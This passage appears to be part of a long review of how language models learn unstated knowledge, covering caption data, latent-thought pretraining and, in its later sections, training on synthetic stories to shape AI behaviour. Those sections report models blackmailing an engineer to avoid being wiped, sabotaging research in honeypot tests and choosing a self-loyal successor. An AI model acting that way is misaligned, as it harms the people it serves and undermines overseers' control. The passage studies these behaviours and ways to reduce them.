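CLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". The test offered four captions, each saying that an object did not have some property, and three were false because the object had it. A model that ignores "not" rates those three above the true one.

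Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and found that scale did not close the gap with human performance. More computing power improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more. It helped very slightly with negation and not at all with spatial relations or time. A model trained with captions translated into English from other languages did worse on three of the four tests, which suggests that people everywhere leave out much the same things.

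Asking people for the missing information changed their captions. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing collections. The table shows how many captions in each set of 100 contained each kind of information.

| Source of the instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
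| COCO (describe the picture) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (include counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (include counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues (include all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People mostly wrote what the instructions asked for. When the researchers kept the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, writers gave more counts and positions, but still no negations and nothing about before or after. The information they left out is relational knowledge in Collins's terms, since they could state it when asked. Captions written by a model needed instructions too. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, and some of the positions it gave were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

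The instructions changed what people wrote, but it is much less certain that they would produce a better model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large new set of captions, so they fine-tuned a LLaVA model on existing data that contained as much counting as their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data. They did not run this experiment for the other three kinds of information.

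Frequency in the training text also explains the scores only partly. Language about before and after is nearly as rare in Molmo's training text as in LAION, yet Molmo did far better on that test. LLaVA's training text contains more spatial language than Molmo's, but its larger model scored 61.7 to Molmo's 87.6, though Molmo also had position data in the form of coordinates. Five of the six commercial models tested, all from 2024, scored above 90 on spatial relations, but negation remained difficult for them, with a best score of 64.7. Their developers keep the training data private, so outsiders can't tell whether scale helped or whether annotators had been asked for the missing information. These models are old by now, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

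### Why captions may differ from stories

Models trained on text may not have the same problem, for several reasons. One is that CLIP learns by matching a picture to the right caption in a batch, and "a cat left of a dog" is easy to pick if no other picture in the batch shows a cat and a dog. Kamath and colleagues observe that CLIP can therefore ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it. A language model has to predict every word, including "left", so each rare mention affects its training. LLaVA also predicts words and still did badly, but it processes pictures with a component trained in the same way as CLIP.

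Captions also omit a different kind of information than stories do. A caption writer leaves out the cat's position because the picture shows it. The position varies from photo to photo, so general knowledge can't supply it, and the model has to learn to connect "left of" with what it sees. A storyteller may leave out paying the bill, which works much the same way in most restaurants. A model can learn this from any text that mentions it, such as a complaint about an overcharge or a guide for tourists, and apply it to stories that don't. Captions are short and contain few such explanations, while a large collection of text has many.

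The large models' success with colors fits this explanation. But the caption results show that a gap can remain despite a very large amount of data. Even 0.1 percent of LAION is about two million captions, and CLIP learned almost nothing about position from them.

### Books for readers who know less

If writers leave out what their readers know, books for small children should leave out less. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, tested this with 496 books for children aged one to six. They took several thousand simple facts that people had listed about everyday things, such as that alligators are long, and counted how often the books stated them. The books stated these facts about three times as often per sentence as ordinary web text, and five times as often per word. A set of classics for older children, including *Alice's Adventures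 in Wonderland*, stated them hardly more often than the web text, which suggests that writers expect children to know such facts by the age of 12.

Romero and Razniewski then trained BERT further on these children's books and had it fill in missing words. On one set of simple facts, BERT ranked the right word first 10.6 percent of the time, up from 9.1 percent, and among its top ten 31.7 percent of the time, up from 25.9 percent. Scores also rose on two other sets but fell slightly on a fourth. The gains shrank when a model was also trained directly on commonsense facts. Human judges comparing two such models preferred the one trained on children's books in 13 percent of cases and the one trained without them in 10 percent, and saw no difference in the rest.

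Some of the improvement may come from style, since picture books use the same kind of short sentence as the test. The books also have their own biases. Before the extra training, BERT's first suggestion for "Bears ___" was "Club". Afterwards, its suggestions included "eat", "walk" and "sleep", but also "sing" and "dance".

For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write many short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Each prompt required a few randomly chosen words so that the stories would vary. Eldan and Li then trained small language models on only these stories. Models with under 10 million parameters wrote fluent and mostly consistent stories of several paragraphs, which much larger models trained on ordinary text had often failed to do. GPT-4 graded the results for grammar, creativity and consistency.

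A small model clearly learns more easily from a small world described in plain words. The experiment is weaker evidence that stories recover what adults leave unsaid, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote them, had already trained on vast amounts of adult writing. Whatever the small models learned about bedtime or hunger had come through a large model, and the stories were a convenient way to pass it on. The experiment doesn't show whether stories by human authors would have worked as well.

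### Steps that a plan needs

A missing step in a procedure can make every later step impossible, so knowing facts about bananas and bears is little evidence that a model can write a complete procedure. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Wenlong Huang and colleagues gave models household tasks and one example plan, then tried to run the resulting plans in a simulated home. Human judges thought about 78 percent of the plans from GPT-3's largest version would accomplish the task, but only about 8 percent of its plans could run in the simulation.

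Many plans failed just because they used words the simulator did not recognize. The simulator also enforced preconditions, so a character had to open the fridge before taking food out. A human reader would fill in that step without noticing, which probably helps explain the judges' high marks. Huang and colleagues then replaced each step with the most similar command the simulator allowed and chose an example close to the task. With these changes, about 73 percent of GPT-3's plans ran, but the judges now approved of only 66 percent, so a plan could run without doing the job.

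Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2023), in *Transferring Procedural Knowledge across Commonsense Tasks*, looked for the same gap in stories. They used pairs of nearly identical stories, one of which is impossible, for instance because somebody writes in a notebook that is somewhere else. The system has to choose the possible story, identify the two conflicting sentences in the other, and give the physical states that cause the conflict, such as the notebook's location. It gets credit for each step only if it also got the earlier steps right.

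| What the system got right | Jiang and colleagues' main model | The same model with added training stories |
|---|---|---|
| The possible story | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Also the conflicting sentences | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| Also the physical states | 27.6% | 11.3% |

In most cases, the model reached the right answer without correctly tracking what had happened to the objects, so the first row alone would wrongly suggest that the problem was almost solved. The extra stories made this failure worse, even though they improved the model's choices on other commonsense tests. The last row is a strict measure, since the model's labels had to match those of human annotators, and readers don't normally track every object either. But people can usually say where the notebook is when asked. The models in this experiment were small by today's standards. Larger ones may well track objects better, but a multiple-choice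 score alone would not show that.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated where a model gets the procedures it can carry out. They estimated how much each of five million training documents had affected the answers that two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, gave to particular questions. For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to matter for many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve such a problem, in worked examples or code.

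The models had therefore learned a method from some documents and applied it to numbers that those documents did not contain. This is better evidence of general procedural knowledge than a correct answer alone, although the researchers could only estimate each document's influence and could search only a sample of the training text. But these documents included the steps. People show their working in mathematics textbooks and forums because students ask for it, whereas most writing gives the result without the reasoning behind it. Researchers have since tried having models write that reasoning, or latent thoughts, into the training text.

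## Adding the omitted reasoning to the training text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe a finished text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. A person reading a research paper stops to recall background and work out how one claim leads to the next. A language model in ordinary pretraining only learns to predict the finished words, so where the writer skipped a hard step, it has to predict the result without working through that step. Ruan and colleagues had a model write out the missing reasoning and background, which they call latent thoughts, and trained on these together with the text. Nobody knows what the writers were thinking, so the latent thoughts are plausible reconstructions at best.

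### Thinking between words

An early version of the idea needed no separate writer. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, took Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on web pages. After every token (a word or part of a word), the training went through three steps:

1. The model wrote several short thoughts about what might come next.
2. It predicted the next few tokens with and without a thought, and a small added network decided how much weight to give each prediction.
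3. Training made a thought more likely in future if it had predicted the real text better than the model's other thoughts at that point.

In one example, the text was a web page on how to make magnesium nitride. The model generated a thought that the reaction starts from magnesium, which helped it predict that the first step is to heat the metal. Such thoughts made little difference to predicting most words, and helped mainly with words that were hard to predict.

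After training on mostly technical and mathematical pages, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent. Training on general web text raised the scores less, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent. Mathematical pages are an unlikely place to learn everyday facts, so the model probably got better at using knowledge it already had. Bransford and Johnson's listeners likewise knew how to do laundry but needed a cue to use that knowledge. CommonsenseQA is a rough measure, however, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that it has many biased questions and poor answers.

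Writing a thought after every token takes a lot of computing. To reduce this, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages, then uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction.

### Writing the thoughts into the data

Ruan and colleagues instead added the thoughts to the training text beforehand. They call the text X and the unstated thought behind it Z, and they model the two together:

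p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought, and p(X | Z) is the probability of the text given that thought. Ordinary pretraining models only p(X), the probability of the text. The method has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reads a chunk and the few chunks before it. It then writes out the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim.
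3. The program puts the thought before its chunk about half the time and after it the rest of the time, with markers to separate the two.
4. The model being trained predicts all of this token by token. When the thought comes first, the model practices thinking and then writing. When the text comes first, it practices working out the thought from the text.

Here is an illustration with an invented thought. The original passage is:

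> She argued with the waiter for a while. Then she picked up her coat and left without paying.

With the thought in italics, it becomes:

> She argued with the waiter for a while. *Diners normally pay for what they order. The soup came cold, and she and the waiter have not agreed on whether she owes anything for it.* Then she picked up her coat and left without paying.

The real training text was mathematical. One page described a method for summarizing data with many variables. Its author wrote that the data had to be centered on zero but did not properly explain why. GPT-4o-mini explained that the measured spread would otherwise partly reflect the data's average.

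Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens from mathematical web pages. Each version in the table was trained for 8 billion tokens, so most went through the same material repeatedly. The scores are percentages on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU science and math |
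|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| About 17 times as many original pages, not repeated | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Pages rephrased in four styles | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Pages with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the rephrased pages, so using that model cannot alone explain why latent thoughts did better than rephrasing with reasoning. Pairing each thought with the text it explained seems to matter, since the MATH score fell to 22.4 when the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks instead.

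Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, tried a simpler version on a larger scale, adding one long thought at the end of each document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without. The model with thoughts scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K. The other scored 19.2 percent, although it was trained on about three times as many original documents.

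### A model that improves its own thoughts

A model trained this way can also write thoughts, so Ruan and colleagues tested whether it could replace GPT-4o-mini. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. This model then wrote thoughts for 1.92 billion tokens of other text, and the researchers retrained the original TinyLlama on that text with the new thoughts. The retrained model wrote the thoughts for the next round, and so on.

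A model that trained on whatever it happened to write might not improve. For each chunk, it therefore wrote four candidate thoughts, and a program gave each one a weight:

w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The term q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes this thought after seeing the text. Dividing by it corrects for thoughts that the model would write often anyway. The program then picked one candidate at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. The table applies this to the last sentence about Maya, with three candidates and illustrative numbers. (Real probabilities of whole passages are far smaller.)

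| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X \| Z) | q(Z \| X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners normally pay, but she is angry about the soup | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.020 | 51% |
| She will take her coat and leave without paying | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 8% |
| Anyone who complains here eats free | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 41% |

The second candidate predicts the sentence best because it repeats the sentence, but it gets a low weight because hardly anyone would have thought of it beforehand. The third is false for nearly all restaurants but still does almost as well as the first, since it would explain why Maya left. The formula favors thoughts that predict the text, whether or not they are true.

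MATH scores improved for three rounds, and for four when the researchers also fine-tuned each model on MATH's practice problems. These models did better than models trained on the same pages without thoughts, even when both had the same total amount of training. The thoughts also improved in some cases. On one page, a washer and a dryer cost $659 together, and the washer costs $91 less than the dryer. The first round's model made a subtraction error and priced the dryer at $380. The second round's model subtracted correctly but gave the washer's price, $284, as the dryer's. By the fourth round, the model had the right answer, $375.

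Without fine-tuning, scores on GSM8K fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained without thoughts. One problem described 54 students in six groups and an activity that needed 12 groups, and asked how many more groups to form. An earlier round's model had solved it, but the fourth round's model took 12 to be the number of students in each group and answered 2 instead of 6. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text weakened the model's understanding of ordinary language, which a model needs for stories.

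### Longer documents from general web text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, moved beyond mathematics. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 164,000 ordinary web documents, about 200 million tokens in all, and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write 32 additional texts for each document. They compared three ways of doing this:

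- Plain rephrasing: the larger model rewrites the document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and the training data mixes these versions with everything else.
- Joined rephrasing: the 32 versions and the original form one long document, which the researchers call a megadoc.
- Latent thoughts: the larger model writes a thought at each of 32 points inside the document, using Ruan and colleagues' request for missing background knowledge and reasoning.

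They then measured how well the trained models predicted other web documents. The middle column shows how many times more original text the usual method would need to predict them equally well.

| Added text | Data efficiency | Gain in average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rephrasing | 1.48 times | 5% |
| Joined rephrasing | 1.64 times | 6% |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 times | 9% |

Adding latent thoughts worked better than plain rephrasing, even though the latent thoughts were shorter on average than the rephrased versions. Part of the advantage came from document length, since joining the rephrased versions into longer documents also helped. With either kind of long document, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, or learn the details of its training text at the expense of its performance on new text.

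PIQA, one of the three tests behind the accuracy figures, covers physical know-how in everyday tasks, while the other two cover science. Kim and colleagues report only the average of the three, so the gain may not have come from everyday knowledge.

### Where the added knowledge comes from

One objection to training a model on its own writing is that it may have nothing to learn from text that contains only what it already knows. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, supports this objection because it holds that processing data cannot add information about its source. Zelikman and colleagues concede that thoughts would, in principle, give no advantage to a model that already predicted text perfectly.

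Real models are imperfect and do only a limited amount of computing for each word. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic still has to work out 17 times 24. Similarly, a model can write down consequences of its knowledge that it could not reach in one step, and then train on them. Seeing the answer also makes the model's task easier, because explaining a result usually takes less skill than finding it.

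Added thoughts could therefore help by making implied content explicit, by supplying knowledge from a stronger model, or by introducing invented content that happens to be useful. Quiet-STaR is the best evidence for the first, because its model improved without thoughts from a stronger one. Ruan and colleagues' repeated procedure is almost as good evidence. It began with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, but the model kept improving from one round to the next without further help.

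The other experiments don't rule out imported knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that it is not the whole explanation, because a student model five times as large gained even more from the same added text. But Llama 3.1 8B had trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much text as the student received, and could have passed on a great deal of knowledge. Earlier work by Suhas Kotha and others, which Kim and colleagues cite, provides a better argument. In that work, Llama 3.1 8B improved its answers about a small set of articles by 16.6 percent after training on its own rephrasings of them, compared with at most 3.5 percent after training repeatedly on the originals.

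Wang and colleagues report that models trained on text with added thoughts can outperform the model that generated the thoughts. One scored 54.7 percent on a difficult science test, while the generating model scored 49.0. However, it had also trained on 350,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, which may explain part of its lead, and it did slightly worse than the generating model on a set of mathematics problems. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also uses a teacher model to insert thoughts between segments of pretraining text, so better results from that method could also come partly from the teacher model's abilities.

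None of these experiments rules out invention, because the researchers measured test scores and predictions, not how many of the thoughts were true. In one example from Ruan and colleagues' data, the writer of a web article explains that water spirals down a bathtub drain because of random currents, not because of the Earth's rotation. A reader asks in a comment why, in that case, the spiral always turns the same way. GPT-4o-mini's thought for this comment was that the Earth's rotation plays a significant role. That is a reasonable guess at what the reader believed, but it is wrong about bathtubs, and the training data presents it in the same way as correct background.

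### From mathematics to stories

Ruan and colleagues worked almost entirely with mathematical web pages, and Wang and colleagues with mathematical and educational ones. Zelikman and colleagues used mathematical pages and general web text. Kim and colleagues used only general web text, which probably includes some stories, but they did not separate their results by type of writing. None of the four tested latent thoughts specifically on stories or on everyday procedures such as recipes, so the results have not been shown to extend from mathematical and expository text to narrative.

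Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case because the missing steps usually follow from what the writer stated, and a wrong step tends to make the stated answer harder to predict. A story, by contrast, often fits several motives or norms equally well.

The prompts may also discourage models from stating the most ordinary knowledge. Wang and colleagues told their model to "skip trivial details", and Ruan and colleagues asked for every word to be informative, a request similar to Grice's maxim of quantity. A model following these instructions may well not write that soup comes in a bowl. People describing photographs stated more obvious facts when researchers asked for them. A model might do the same, but none of the four experiments tested this.

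Selecting thoughts by how well they predict the text has a similar weakness. If the story had said only that Maya ate her soup and went home, a thought about paying the bill would have done little to predict the text, and the procedure would probably have dropped it. But the procedure could keep a thought based on the wrong norm if it fit the words as well as the Indian reader's judgment of the old wedding dress did. The next round of training would then treat that thought as part of the story's meaning.

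## Stories written to shape how language models behave

Latent thoughts fill gaps in existing text. A developer can also have a model write new stories, with characters who behave as the developer would like, and train on those. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this after Claude 4 did badly in a test. In the test, a model that handles an organization's email learns that someone called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose the affair, and other companies' models also resorted to blackmail in such tests.

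### Where safety training runs out

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, the training that made the model more capable might have done so, or the safety training might not have covered situations of this kind. They think the third explanation is largely correct. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, but in the test the model acts by itself.

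They hypothesize that when safety training did not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and the AIs in many science fiction stories behave badly. On this view, the model continues Kyle's story much as SAM continued a restaurant visit, by supplying what usually happens next. It follows a descriptive norm about how AIs behave in fiction.

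Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the prompt was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. Its good behavior was therefore partly tied to the character that safety training had given it. The experiment does not show that the bad behavior came from stories, because a model could also have learned from news reports, office emails or history books that people under threat use whatever leverage they have.

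### Narrative in ordinary training text

If models do fall back on stories, it matters which stories they were trained on, but researchers had hardly measured this. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) examined DOLMA, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens from web pages, Reddit, books, Wikipedia and other sources, almost all in English. They scored three-sentence passages on 12 features instead of sorting texts into stories and other writing. The features included how far a passage presents events from one character's point of view, how much it reveals of that character's thoughts, how clearly it establishes a time and place, and how often one event leads to another. They annotated 400 passages by hand, had a large language model label thousands more, and trained smaller models on those labels to score about 13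 million.

On average, the passages scored close to the minimum on all five features that concern characters, such as their thoughts, emotions and conflicts. Dates and place names were much more common. Reddit and the old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on perspective and conflict and lower on grounding in time, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Tutorials were concrete but scored low on most other features. So writing that explains how to do something mostly doesn't show what a person was thinking while doing it, and a model has to connect the instructions with the thinking.

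The study does not show what share of DOLMA consists of stories, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative passages. They also did not test whether any of these features affects a model's behavior, and the features do not distinguish stories about AI from stories about other subjects.

### Training on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested the effect of writing about AI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, varying only the content about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. For two others, they kept the web text and added machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and passages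 of science fiction. One model's added documents showed AIs behaving as their developers intended, while the other's showed AIs that did not.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents described the situations in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want.

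| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

These results fit the fallback hypothesis well, particularly the last row, where the improvement extended to situations that the documents did not cover. Part of the effect lasted through later training. After all the models received the same chat training and were prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

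One result that fits less well is that, after the chat training, the model given extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If so, a developer cannot predict a finished model's behavior just by counting the good and bad characters in its training text.

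The added documents were also unlike most stories. Each one described what an AI did in a risky situation and explained why it avoided the alternative. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report testing actual fiction. They had 5,219 public domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn traveled with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another 28,872 stories featured a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Both sets of stories worked much less well than the documents.

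The researchers offer several possible reasons. Unlike the stories, the documents resembled the test questions. The stories were mostly plot, scenery and other characters, and the good AI was often not the main character. A model of this size may also be unable to generalize from kindness on a raft to the right choice about a successor. The stories about the virtuous being did have some effect when the prompt told the model that it was that being, so the model had learned something about how that character behaves.

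### How Anthropic produced its stories

Anthropic based its stories on its constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave and what it should put first when its goals conflict. Kutasov and colleagues used more than one method to write stories from it.

The first experiment used a base model, which has only been through pretraining and continues whatever text it receives. The prompt contained the constitution, then a note that Claude had come to understand this document deeply and had then written some stories about superintelligent AI, and finally a title. The base model continued with the story.

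For the larger collection of documents, which also included some stories, they used Claude and worked in five steps:

1. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divided each type into subtypes, which gave several thousand in all. One was a French podcast known for doubting progress in AI.
3. It drafted documents of each subtype with the constitution in front of it. A blog post could quote the constitution, but the instructions said that a science fiction story should not even mention that it existed.
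4. A fresh copy of Claude criticized each draft and rewrote it to fit the constitution better.
5. Claude scored the results for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers used the scores to filter out the weaker ones.

They call training on such texts synthetic document fine-tuning. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the documents word by word, not to answer questions about them. In most experiments, they trained a base model on the documents and then on a small, general set of chats, so that it would respond like an assistant. They trained a comparison model without the documents.

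The researchers then ran what they call honeypot tests, which tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The stories were not about any of these situations, and the constitution does not mention them directly.

### What the stories changed

Kutasov and colleagues report three main results with stories, each with a different mixture of text.

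| Added text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million tokens of fiction alone | No added documents | Significantly less misbehavior in honeypot tests |
| A large set of constitutional documents with many positive stories | No added documents | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| About 12,000 stories (30 million tokens), mixed with other documents | The other documents alone | Blackmail and other misbehavior fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 |

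The first result is the best evidence that fiction can do this by itself. The second is the most striking, but it doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Training on a similar collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent.

The third result isolates the effect of one kind of story. The researchers wanted characters with what they call good mental health, who set boundaries, cope with their own self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Many of the plots were ordinary awkward exchanges with users. The narration described the character's thoughts and feelings and how it reached its decision, details that most passages in DOLMA lack.

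Kutasov and colleagues are not sure that mental health contributed to the result. They say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. The stories also added 30 million tokens of training, and in other experiments larger collections of documents did better than smaller ones.

### Right actions and reasons for them

A separate group of experiments used chat transcripts instead of stories to compare examples of good behavior with and without much explanation. The researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of situations like the honeypot tests and kept the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its misbehavior rate only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test.

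They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as a description of an assistant that thinks carefully about its role and strongly opposes deception. They removed the instruction before training the model on these responses. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and after training the rate fell to about 3 percent.

| Training transcripts | Tokens | Misbehavior afterwards |
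|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant resists and reasons more about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with a larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the transcripts in the last row, the assistant faces no temptation. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defenses act without waiting for human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold and talks through what the engineer should find out first. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate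 was 19 percent.

The comparison doesn't cleanly separate actions from reasons, because the assistant sometimes gave a reason even without the extra instruction. In one published example, it refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The better transcripts gave more and better reasons, but they may have differed in other ways too. Still, the gap between 15 and 3 percent is large, and it is easy to see why reasons might help. Someone who watches a diner pay learns what to do with a bill, and hearing why the diner pays also lets them work out what to do when the waiter forgets to bring one. In Kang Lee's experiment, the one moral story that made children more honest also had a father explaining what was good about telling the truth.

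### Was anything left unstated?

The norms in Anthropic's stories had already been spelled out in the constitution, which the model that wrote the stories had in its prompt. Anthropic's success with the stories therefore doesn't show that fiction can pass on norms that nobody spells out. With Quixote and Story Shaping, too, much of what the agent seemed to learn from a story had come from the people who set up the experiment.

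The stories were probably quite explicit too. The instruction not to mention the constitution kept its name out of them, but a narrator could still state its principles in other words. In the mental health stories, the narrator was supposed to describe thinking that an ordinary storyteller would leave the reader to infer, which makes these stories similar to text with latent thoughts added. In the experiments that mixed stories with constitutional documents, the training data also included the principles in plain form.

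The texts did not state how to apply the principles to a case like Kyle's. The model had to infer from general honesty and restraint, or from a calm conversation with a rude customer, that it should leave the affair out of it. That inference is useful, but it differs from working out a norm that no text states, as a reader of Harold Shambaugh's story would have to do to see why the Norwegian was angry.

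Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that models could learn values in this stronger sense. They propose rewriting all of a model's training text as the experiences of one first-person narrator who reads books, talks to teachers and grows up. Aydin and colleagues expect a model to absorb values from such a text without anyone listing them, since children can become decent people without ever reciting the rules they live by. They did no experiments, and in their sample of the text a grandfather states the lesson outright, telling the child, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you".

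### Models that infer what no text told them

Experiments without moral content give better evidence that models can learn unstated things. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between known cities and a city labelled with a code. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer questions about it, even though no training document had identified the city and the prompt included none of the distances. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could also report whether the coin was biased. However, the method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

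Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to give archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it named the telegraph as an important recent invention. None of the training examples mentioned the date. The model seems to have generalized from the names to the sort of writer who would use them, and answered other questions as that writer would.

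Both results concern facts that the training data left little doubt about. For example, a large enough set of distances fits only one place on the map. Stories usually leave more than one interpretation open, which is why the Indian reader could misjudge the bride's old dress.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to the question because its unstated content is in stories. The researchers generated conversations in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or through a hard time such as a bereavement. They had a model turn these into short stories whose narration hinted at the helper's feelings. For example, one helper's fingers rest on the keyboard like a pianist's, while another's stop mid-keystroke. The helpers never say what they like, and they always give good advice. Two other models read every story, and the researchers discarded any in which either model found the preference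 stated outright.

Researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 such stories and then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task.

| Stories used for training | Chose the spreadsheet | Chose a logic puzzle over a comforting book or film |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Narration without hints | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets and dislike giving comfort | 66% | 61% |
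| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets and like giving comfort | 16% | 32% |

The model took on a preference that nobody in the stories stated, and to some extent applied it to puzzles, which the stories did not contain. In this report's terms, the preference is unstated but is not a norm, because nobody in the stories thinks that people ought to like spreadsheets or disapproves of those who don't.

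In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was under 1 percent.

The characters in these stories were all human, and the researchers found in preliminary tests that stories about AIs did not have a much larger effect. Whether a character resembled the assistant mattered more. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, such as suddenly talking about bees or about crows, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. This makes the fallback hypothesis broader than Kutasov and colleagues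 put it, since a model may draw on advice columns and novels as well as science fiction. It may also help explain why Huckleberry Finn's loyal companion had so little effect, if he is not much like a chat assistant.

### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these experiments compares stories that enact a norm without naming it with plain statements of the same norm. A suitable norm would be one that the model cannot already know, for example that in some invented town, whoever sits down last pours the water. Researchers would then train copies of one model on different texts of equal length:

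- Stories in which people follow the custom, or break it and get cold looks, and nobody ever explains it.
- Articles and guidebooks that state the custom and say that people in the town take it seriously.
- Stories about the same town in which nobody pours any water.

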